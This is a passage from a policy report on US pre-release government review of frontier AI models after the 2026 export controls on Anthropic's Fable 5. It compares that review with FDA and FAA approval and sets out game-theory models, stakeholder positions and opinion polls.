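Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded access, before broad release, to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to have its engineers work alongside the testers, set aside computing power for them and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort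 an attack takes and how easily someone could discover the method.

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also reports that the controls ended after a set of security commitments. Anthropic presented the commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, and it probably would have made some of them anyway, but it made them while its most powerful products were off the market.

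William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, had expected this kind of settlement. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, he wrote that the company would probably add defences and testing until the government was satisfied, but he doubted that any such fix would be permanent. He also warned that strict controls push foreign customers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to build their own.

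### Whether the review is voluntary in name only

The June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models, but ten days later Commerce demanded a licence, as a critic noted in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials and the company had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and "approve" is a word a licensing authority would use.

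But Lutnick was describing the end of an export restriction. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June without needing or seeking his approval. Commerce imposed the controls after the release, under a law separate from the order, and withdrew them after 18 days. A true licensing system would have required permission before the launch and applied to every developer with a comparable model.

These objections are weaker for the next launch. The legal theory behind the letter doesn't require a model to be on sale already, so Commerce could send a similar letter the day before a release. The withdrawal followed concessions, and Lutnick had kept the right to adjust the restrictions if circumstances changed. A developer deciding whether to cooperate will consider everything the government can do to it, not only what the executive order says.

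Asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. This is better evidence of pressure than Lutnick's choice of verb, because it ties a legal threat directly to staying out of the voluntary process. But it was one official's answer at a budget hearing, and the government hasn't made it a written policy.

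The Fable 5 case doesn't fit that threat well. Anthropic had already let the government test its safeguards, so the order can't have been a penalty for refusing a review. On Sacks's account, officials punished the company for refusing to act on what they believed they had learned. Meta has no testing agreement with CAISI, and no export order against it has been reported, although officials may have been less worried about its models.

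The threat of export restrictions is also weaker against developers that publish their models' weights. Export rules generally exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that models with published weights have so far avoided these restrictions.

"Voluntary in name only" is therefore too strong a description of the testing, since no American developer is known to have suffered for declining it. The phrase is more accurate for a company that wants to release a model with strong hacking abilities despite an official request to hold it back.

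### Whether companies behaved differently afterwards

According to *The Once and Future Fable 4*, the policy analyst Dean Ball expected American companies to freeze new public releases until the government had resolved the Fable 5 dispute. OpenAI still released an update of GPT-5.5-Cyber and a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only to limited audiences. The suspension may have made OpenAI more willing to agree to the Sol preview, but the company's talks with officials about the model had reportedly begun before Anthropic's shutdown.

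Anthropic's behaviour changed more visibly. The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ended on 30 June, but the company said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more of its partners at home and abroad. It did much the same with Mythos 5.1 in September, though it offered Fable 5.1 to the public.

Anthropic had already started with a small group when it released Mythos Preview in April, and it gave its own reasons for doing so. After June, developers began to mention the government when they explained who could have a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic with Mythos 5 and 5.1, and Google with Gemini 4 Argon. The suspension may have taught them to settle access with officials first. But Trump's June order, signed ten days before the shutdown, had already invited them to do so, and the models were getting better at hacking, so the companies may have had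 enough reason without the suspension.

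## Lessons from medicines, aircraft and formal models

Companies need official approval to sell a new medicine or airliner in the United States, and researchers have studied how well that works. Their findings are relevant to short deadlines and reliance on the company's own experts, two features of AI review that are too recent to have much of a record. Economists and game theorists have also modelled how companies behave when they choose the evidence for approval or race each other to launch.

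### Medicines approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs to target dates. In 2008 it promised to decide on 90% of them within 10 months of the application, or within six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The schedule had helped cut the average review from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law requires the agency to meet the targets, and a drug stays off the market if its review runs late.

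*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems once on sale than drugs it had more time to review. Reviewers who are running out of time may approve a drug that they would otherwise have examined for longer.

Another possible explanation is that drugs with ambiguous evidence take longer to judge, so their reviews are more likely to run up to the deadline, and these drugs are also more likely to cause trouble later. In that case, drugs approved close to the deadline would cause more trouble even if the deadline made none of them more dangerous.

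Later studies found the same pattern but didn't fully settle the cause. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that deadlines make decisions pile up just before them, and that these last-minute approvals had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* describes a study of new treatments the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But treatments reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest, perhaps because they were the easy cases, so a quick review is not in itself a bad sign.

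The best evidence that haste does harm comes from deadlines that have nothing to do with the drug. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later caused more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The date doesn't make a drug harder to judge, so difficulty alone can't easily explain this result. But officials choose which applications to finish before a holiday, and that choice might favour weaker ones.

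Slow reviews also do harm. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay in favour of faster access, recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 argument that stricter drug rules introduced in 1962 had greatly delayed new medicines without measurably improving safety. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the median review time has since fallen from 26.6 months, before review deadlines began, to about 9.9 months in recent years, while the number of approvals has risen.

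The deadline in Representative Gottheimer's bill would put reviewers under more pressure than the FDA's targets do, because a developer could launch its model if the government missed the deadline. An FDA reviewer with an unexplained result can miss the target, but an NSA reviewer who had one on the last day would have to make a recommendation immediately or let the model go on sale. The drug studies suggest that such last-minute decisions would be among the least reliable.

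### Certification work done by the manufacturer

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane's design. According to Good Morning America, the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers under a program that Congress requires. Boeing employees therefore checked parts of the plane on the government's behalf.

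Those employees answered to both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents who did this work said they felt "undue pressure" from Boeing's management to decide in the company's interest, according to a statement published by the House Transportation Committee (2020).

The inquiry's findings about MCAS, a flight-control software system, are even more relevant to AI. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and investigators linked it to both crashes. The committee found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty, which reduced the FAA's scrutiny. The FAA was relying on Boeing to identify which systems needed close review.

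The 737 Max met the existing standards but was still unsafe, and a lack of expertise wasn't the main reason. Several Boeing engineers and test pilots had raised concerns about the aircraft's software, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, but nobody fixed the problems. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

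The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and not everyone shared its view of the certification process. An earlier expert review had found the process effective, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The FAA replied to the report that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Both sides may be partly right, because a process that works for familiar designs can still fail when a company describes a new and dangerous feature as a minor one.

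AI review also depends on companies' cooperation at the same early stage. Under the June order, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered, so one that underestimated its model's hacking abilities might never ask. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, who would have a reason to keep the client happy. But CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests on the models they get, and AI companies' engineers don't approve models on the government's behalf. The danger is greatest for models and abilities that the developer doesn't mention.

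### The case for approval, and the case against

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system for frontier AI based on the FAA's certification of aircraft designs. The regulator would base its decisions on experiments that demonstrated a model's safety, and in some cases a developer would need approval even to build a model.

An approval system would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under voluntary review the testers have to persuade the developer to wait. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with AI. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* adds that approval gives officials access to valuable information before a risk spreads, and that the FDA built its own expertise this way.

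Supporters also want governments to act before a disaster forces them to. The United States began requiring approval before new medicines could be sold only after a poisonous one killed more than 100 people in 1937, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Aviation leaders, by contrast, backed the 1926 law that made some certification compulsory because they thought aircraft couldn't reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. AI developers might benefit in the same way if approval made hospitals or banks more willing to buy their models.

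Opponents object mainly to the delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that newer AI models often replace older ones after only 10 to 15 months. It also argues that delaying a general-purpose model holds up all its uses, including reading medical scans and finding software flaws, and so could do more harm than delaying a treatment.

The strength of this objection depends on the length of the review. If a review took 9.9 months, the FDA's recent median, a model would wait for between two thirds and nearly all of its expected time on the market. A 30-day review would take up 7% to 10% of that time, which is a real drawback but does not amount to a ban.

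Approval could also favour large companies. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval in October 2026. An AI analyst quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* replied that only the biggest developers could afford to comply. He preferred that companies buy insurance from independent insurers, who would assess the models' safety. A regulator could spare most small companies by reviewing only the most capable models. Insurance would be harder to get right, because an insurer needs much the same test results as a regulator to set a sensible price and has no record of past AI catastrophes to base it on.

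### Where the comparison with medicines fails

A pill's ingredients stay the same after approval, but developers keep changing AI models. The FDA already has this problem with medical devices built on generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency notes that such a device can change when its maker updates the underlying model, its instructions, its safeguards or the user interface, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

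The agency partly solves this problem for AI devices in general by authorising planned modifications in advance. Manufacturers must describe the modifications, set out how they will make them and assess the likely effects, as R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance* explains. A frontier developer could do this for a new filter, but it would have more trouble with further training because it often can't predict which new abilities the model will acquire.

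Medicines also have an intended use. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition and weighs the benefits and risks for patients who have it. General-purpose AI has no single intended use, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that rules for whole models therefore tend to rely on technical properties such as computing power, which makes them "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". CAISI and UK AISI get around this partly by testing for particular dangers, such as hacking. These tests can show whether a model is dangerous, but not whether its benefits justify the danger, which is what drug regulators decide.

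Finally, a drug trial measures an outcome that everyone has agreed on in advance, such as how many patients are alive after five years. AI has no such agreed measure, and *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) reports that even health products have no settled benchmarks for good performance.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests evaluating generative AI devices somewhat as doctors are evaluated. A device would first be tested on its clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. Its maker would then have to show that it worked under real or realistic conditions. The second stage is harder to apply to frontier models, because testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, and a model may recognise a simulated one.

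### A model in which the company chooses the evidence

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models approval as a game between a company and an evaluator. The product is either good or bad, and neither side knows which. The company pays for research, and both sides see each result as it arrives. Approval is worth the same to the company whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator gains from approving a good product, loses from approving a bad one and gets nothing from a rejection. Both sides prefer earlier gains.

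Each result raises or lowers the probability that the product is good. The company gives up if that probability falls too low, and the product gets approval if it rises high enough. Where these two limits lie depends on the rules:

- **The company has authority.** It makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request, so it stops its research as soon as the evaluator would rather approve than reject.
- **Neither side commits in advance.** The evaluator can keep asking for more research. Because it doesn't pay for that research, it sets a higher standard, and the company gives up sooner.
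- **The evaluator commits to a standard before research starts.** It chooses a lower standard than it would without the commitment, because a target within reach keeps the company testing.

Suppose the evaluator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 9 from approving a bad one. It will approve a product once it is 90% sure that the product is good, because the expected gain (0.9 × 1) then equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9). Suppose also that 500 of 1,000 products are good and that research costs nothing and takes no time.

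If the company has authority, it stops testing at exactly 90%. The evaluator then approves about 556 products, of which 500 are good and 56 are bad. It gains 500 from the good ones and loses about 500 from the bad ones, so it is no better off than if it had rejected everything. This happens without anyone lying or hiding a result, because the company stops testing once it has enough evidence for approval. If the evaluator had committed to requiring near certainty, it would have approved the 500 good products and almost none of the bad ones.

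This ranking largely reverses when research is expensive or delay does harm. A demanding standard makes companies abandon good products too early, and an evaluator that ignores the company's gains may demand too much evidence. Leaving authority with the company is then often better for the two sides combined. However expensive the research or harmful the delay, both sides do better if the evaluator commits to a standard than if it keeps asking for more evidence.

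That result is the most useful for American AI review. In July, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that no one knew what had made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. A developer in that position can't tell how much evidence will satisfy officials. If the formal model is right, announcing a standard in advance would help both developers and officials. Officials could describe the standard while keeping the test tasks secret.

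The model's assumptions fit AI review only loosely. Developers and governments publish only some of their results, so a company can withhold bad ones as well as stop testing early. In the model, the evaluator can also refuse approval, which officials can't do under voluntary review.

### What a test is worth if the company may ignore it

An invented example shows how much depends on the company's response. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. A government test catches 60% of flaws and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models. On average, 1,000 launches would then produce these results:

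| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flawed models** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Sound models** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 24%. A pass lowers it to about 2.3% (20 out of 875). Even with a reasonably good test, most alarms are false because most models are sound.

Now let L be the loss from launching a flawed model, A the cost of dealing with an alarm and D the cost of making every launch wait for the test. If the developer repairs every flaw that the test detects, the review prevents a loss in 3% of launches and causes an alarm in 12.5%. It pays when:

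0.03 × L > 0.125 × A + D

If an alarm costs $20 million and the wait costs $5 million, the right-hand side is $7.5 million. Review is then worthwhile if a flawed launch would cost more than $250 million.

The result changes if the company may ignore the alarm. Suppose it acts on a share *a* of alarms, without knowing which are real. The benefit and the cost of alarms both shrink to that share, but every launch still has to wait:

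0.03 × a × L > 0.125 × a × A + D

| Share of alarms the company acts on | Review pays if a flawed launch would cost more than |
|---|---|
| **All** | $250 million |
| **Half** | $417 million |
| **One in five** | $917 million |
| **None** | It never pays |

However, a company will decide whether to ignore an alarm by comparing the $20 million cost of acting with what it expects to lose by launching anyway. If a flawed launch would do $500 million of damage, the expected damage after an alarm is 24% of that, or $120 million. A company that had to pay for all of it would act, but one that expected to pay only a tenth, because other people would bear most of the damage, would expect to lose $12 million and would launch.

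With $500 million at stake, review gains society $7.5 million per launch if the company always acts on alarms and loses it $5 million if the company never does. A legal duty to repair flaws would restore the gain. So would any expected penalty above $8 million for ignoring an alarm, because the company's own expected loss would then exceed $20 million. The threat of export controls can therefore matter even if officials rarely carry it out. But a company under that pressure would also act on the 95 false alarms, so the threat does more good if the test is accurate.

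The same figures can be used to compare deadlines. Suppose a shorter test halves the cost of waiting to $2.5 million but catches only 40% of flaws, with the same rate of false alarms. If the company always acts on the result, the extra flaws caught by the longer test justify the longer wait only if a flawed launch would cost more than about $270 million.

These calculations include only a test's effect on the launch in question. They leave out what the government learns about future threats, and they treat every serious flaw as equally harmful.

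### Pledges between competing developers

A company may also ignore an alarm because a rival is about to launch. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models this kind of race. In each round, two developers choose whether to work safely or unsafely, and they share a market worth b. Working safely costs c. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one and gets a correspondingly larger share of the market, so a safe developer facing an unsafe rival earns b ÷ (s + 1) − c.

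Take a market worth 12, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe developer that moves twice as fast. Suppose also that unsafe work costs the developer 2 per round in accidents, on average. The payoffs in each round are then:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer works safely** | 5 | 3 |
| **Developer works unsafely** | 6 | 4 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff from unsafe work whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 4 each. They would get 5 each if both worked safely.

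A regulator that punishes all unsafe work could slow useful products for little gain in safety. This would happen if accidents reduced payoffs by only 0.5 per round, because two unsafe developers would then earn 5.5 each, more than they would by working safely.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to make a binding promise to work safely, and punishing only those who break it. In the example, a penalty of 2 would be enough to deter cheating, because a developer that cheated on a safe partner would earn 4 instead of the 5 it would get by keeping its promise. If accidents did little harm, the two developers would not make the promise.

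The researchers study this in a population of developers in which more successful strategies spread. They find that promises backed by penalties lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every version of a short race they consider, whether other developers or an institution impose the penalties.

This supports voluntary commitments only if breaking them carries a penalty. The White House Accord sets none. California's SB 53 comes closer, because it holds large developers to their own safety frameworks, but its fines are small compared with the value of launching a frontier model early. The formal model also has a weakness as a guide to policy, because developers decide whether to make a promise based on their own losses and may decline one that would protect everyone else.

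*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a laboratory version of the race based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and that falling behind pushed them towards unsafe work. If companies behave the same way, a developer that is catching up has the strongest reason to skip a voluntary review, even though it may have had the least time to test its model.

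## What officials, developers, critics and the public say

The Trump administration wants developers to cooperate with government testers voluntarily, while Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a law to require it. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, would leave safety mostly to the developers and the courts. Representative Lori Trahan wants accredited private organisations to do most of the checking. Poll respondents generally favour compulsory testing, but the margin depends heavily on the question asked. These statements and polls are evidence of what people want and expect from review, not of whether it makes launches safer.

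### Voluntary cooperation

Trump promised in the June executive order to "work closely with industry" so that the best and most secure technology would reach users quickly (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The main advantage of this approach is speed. Officials and developers can agree on a test within weeks and change the terms when models gain new abilities, whereas Congress may need years to pass a law and years more to amend it. A willing company may also lend testers its engineers and show them unfinished safeguards.

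The obvious weakness is that a developer can refuse, so voluntary review works worst on the companies that most want to avoid it.

Not all officials wanted a voluntary system. An early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory, according to reports cited by Tom's Hardware. But a government official called the whole effort unnecessary and said only "doomers" wanted it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. "Doomers" is a dismissive name for people who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

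### Testing required by law

At an event in Washington on 17 November, Gottheimer argued that voluntary testing can't replace national-security oversight. He wants the government "actually looking at these models before they're deployed", MeriTalk reported. A model that can break into a power company's network is equally dangerous whether or not its developer is willing to work with government testers. His bill would therefore require developers to submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release.

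The best reply is that Congress can require a test without providing people who can do it well. Gottheimer partly agrees, at least about the agencies that defend infrastructure, and wants Congress to check whether CISA has enough staff and money. On 12 November Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, roughly 3% more than the year before, including more than $60 million to fill critical positions. But that money is mainly for defending networks, and the NSA would still need its own people to review models under the bill.

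A law could also slow American companies while their Chinese competitors carry on, which is Sacks's main objection.

### Little or no government role before release

Sacks was the White House AI czar until March and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In June he warned that an "FDA for AI" could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, which he estimated at six to nine months. He said he saw "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe but was open to evidence of a real problem. He also described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

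By September, Sacks was telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted them to stop asking for an approval process and an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers.

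This argument has some force because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to test carefully, and no official has to guess in advance which models are dangerous. But courts award damages only after someone has been hurt. A victim of a cyberattack might never learn which model the attacker used, and the damage might exceed what the developer could pay. Sacks himself criticised Anthropic in June for not fixing or withdrawing Fable 5, so he doesn't seem to think officials should always wait for a lawsuit.

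Constantin compares his position with Europe's. From 9 December, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the EU also has the AI Act, which imposes duties before release.

Analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have made a narrower argument than Sacks. Juan Londoño objected to the June order because officials could use their say over early access against companies they disliked. In July, Cato complained that nobody knew what made a model too dangerous to release. Both objections are to unchecked discretion rather than to all government access before release, and clear public rules would partly answer them.

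Some critics of the order want more regulation. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by thezvi, reports that policy analyst Dean Ball and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the planned system was probably worse than nothing. Yet Ball supports a federal law on frontier models that would override state laws.

### Independent private testers

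Trahan argues that the federal government can't verify every AI model itself, "nor should it try". In a statement quoted by thezvi, she proposes that the government accredit private organisations to work inside frontier companies, assess their safety practices and call in federal or state enforcers when a company falls short. She also wants the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and submit to outside audits.

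Private organisations can often hire specialists faster and pay them more than a government agency can. Testers who work inside a company can also examine its decisions for months, while a government team may get the finished model for a few weeks.

Gottheimer replies that outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His objection is strong for tests that involve classified information about weapons, but weaker for checking whether a company followed its own safety framework.

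Another difficulty is whether auditors are independent. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, the nonprofit evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal systems. Trahan's proposal would let the government accredit auditors, and presumably revoke their accreditation, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

### Delay and competition with China

Sacks estimates the American lead at six to nine months. If testing delayed every American frontier model by 30 days while developers kept training their next models, the lead in released products would shrink to about five to eight months, and later launches wouldn't shrink it further. With the full 60 days allowed by Gottheimer's bill, it would fall to about four to seven months.

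The loss would be larger if a developer needed the income or user feedback from one model to build the next. It could also be smaller than these figures suggest, because some competitors train their models on the answers that released American models give, so a later launch would delay those competitors too. China also requires approval before most chatbots open to the public, so its companies face delays at home.

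American review does little about models that Chinese developers publish for anyone to download. Gottheimer has separately proposed the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar these models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

### Who becomes a trusted partner

Under the June order, developers and officials would jointly choose the organisations that get a covered model early. Londoño warned that this kind of involvement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware, which takes the remark from The Register, points to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, said in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority was apparently "taking down Anthropic".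 His remarks came two weeks after Trump signed the order and days after Commerce suspended access to Fable 5.

Officials could favour or punish both developers and the businesses that hope to use their models. Suppose two banks compete for the same customers and only one becomes a trusted partner. That bank can use the new model for six weeks to repair its software, which is the purpose of the early access. Its staff may also learn how to build better products with the model before the other bank can try it.

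In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) think a delay matters less when it affects all companies equally, because they keep roughly the same positions relative to each other. They expect the main commercial effects when a competitor gets early access or a business urgently needs something in the delayed model.

Supporters of the order can reply that its purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, and somebody has to choose which hospitals and power companies get access first. Developers already made such choices without officials, as Anthropic did in April, and they can reject a recipient the government suggests. But the order doesn't require officials to publish their criteria or explain why they excluded an applicant, so outsiders would struggle to detect favouritism. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals would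 address much of the objection without ending early access.

### Expertise, leaks and smaller developers

Some commentators also objected to the Treasury's leading role because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among its main areas of expertise (Mondaq, 2026). The NSA decides which models are covered, which partly answers this criticism.

Developers also worry about leaks. Mondaq points out that the order leaves the agencies to work out the details of its confidentiality rules later, including how to protect model weights and trade secrets. The agencies have not yet published their framework. A developer could reduce the risk by letting officials use the model through its own servers, so that the weights never leave the company, but more people would still learn what the model can do and how its safeguards work.

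Government review could hurt small companies even if officials never reviewed their products. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a business that uses a frontier model with a known fault. If the developer has fixed the fault in its next model, a 30-day hold would leave the business using the old one for another month, and a small firm may have to take engineers off other work to get around the fault.

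Compulsory review could be hardest on developers of open-weight models. If the NSA recommended a filter, a company that sells access to its model could install the filter on its own servers, but anyone who downloaded an open model might be able to remove it. Officials might therefore object to the model being published at all. Even if the review were short and free, the developer could lose the only form of release it had planned.

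Secrecy also divides officials and developers, though publishing the procedure and its deadlines would help developers prepare without revealing the test tasks.

### Where the companies stand

OpenAI's public position moved furthest towards compulsory rules during 2026. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft order with its 90-day voluntary review, according to The Decoder. In June, Sam Altman accepted a limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request but disliked officials choosing customers. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three weeks later its president signed the voluntary White House Accord. Signing was compatible with still wanting a law, but it showed that OpenAI would accept much less than it had asked for.

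**Anthropic** now also supports legislation that would give the government real power over releases, although it objected when Commerce shut off Fable 5. Its draft bill and Dario Amodei's November outline both allow a government veto in principle, but the bill would make officials persuade a judge first.

**Google** and **Microsoft** have agreements with CAISI, which show that they accept voluntary testing but not whether they would support a law requiring it.

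**Meta** signed the Accord but has no known testing agreement with CAISI. **xAI** has signed both. The Washington Post reported that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who run Meta and xAI, helped persuade Trump to cancel the May signing. Musk and Meta dispute this. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg's call. The reported calls are therefore weak evidence of either company's policy.

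### What the polls found

Several American polls in 2026 asked directly about testing or safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, surveyed Republican voters, and The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported the results on 14 May. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested several wordings on likely voters a week after Trump signed the June order. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, surveyed adults while Fable 5 was suspended. The most recent is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September.

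| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Americans for Responsible Innovation** | Released 14 May; 750 Republican voters | Should independent testing of the most advanced systems "be required by law", should companies test voluntarily, or should there be no standards? | 71% by law, 17% voluntary, 12% none |
| **AI Policy Institute** | 10–11 June; 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
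| **AI Policy Institute** | Same poll | Support or oppose federal national-security testing? | 59% support, 23% oppose |
| **Verasight** | 18–19 June; 1,690 adults | Support or oppose required independent review before deployment? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| **Verasight** | Same poll | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree over safety? | 49% government, 16% companies, 35% not sure |
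| **Quinnipiac University Poll** | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

Support for regulation was already high before the launches that caused most of the year's disputes. In a survey of 1,330 adults completed in March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

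Party makes little difference to most of these answers. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review process before release. Age made more difference, with only 50% of voters under 35 preferring mandatory review to voluntary review.

The public seems to want both government rules and private testing. Gallup, working with the think tank SCSP, found that majorities support government regulation and testing by independent experts. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

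These polls surveyed the public or voters, not specialists. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Among Republicans, 38% chose the government and 9% chose Anthropic.

### How wording changes the answers

Public support for mandatory rules depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but preferred required review to voluntary review by only 65% to 22%. The second question is closer to the choice Congress faces, because the United States already has voluntary review.

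Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. The institute gave some of the wordings to different parts of the sample. If two wordings each went to half the respondents, each result would have a margin of error of about six points, so a difference between 65% and 71% could easily be chance. The gap between 59% and 78% would almost certainly be too large for that. Support was lowest for national-security testing, which is the closest of the eight to what the American government already does.

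Describing the danger as established also raises support. In the Verasight poll, 80% would let the government block a system "found to pose a risk". Only 49% thought the government should have the final say when it and a developer disagree about whether there is a serious risk, as the Commerce Department and Anthropic did over Fable 5.

Part of that drop comes from people who weren't sure. The answers on independent review add up to 100% without them, but 35% chose "not sure" on the final say. Among those who picked a side on that question, about 75% chose the government.

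Comparisons with medicine have a less predictable effect. In the May poll, half of Republicans chose a safety review like the FDA's for new drugs, while 71% wanted testing required by law. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 68% of all voters preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a lighter approach. The polls had different samples and offered different alternatives, so the drug comparison may not be why fewer Republicans chose the FDA-style review.

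Earlier poll questions can influence answers to later ones, as Fox News (2026) warns in the notes to its own AI poll. In the published results of Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a question about AI being used to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail people comes just before one about whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. If respondents saw the questions in that order, many would have had these worst cases in mind when they answered the second.

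The Quinnipiac question is fairer in one respect because it mentions a drawback, but it doesn't ask people to choose between safety and staying ahead of China. In the same poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead was important, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear which goal people would put first. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most people wanted slower development but also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

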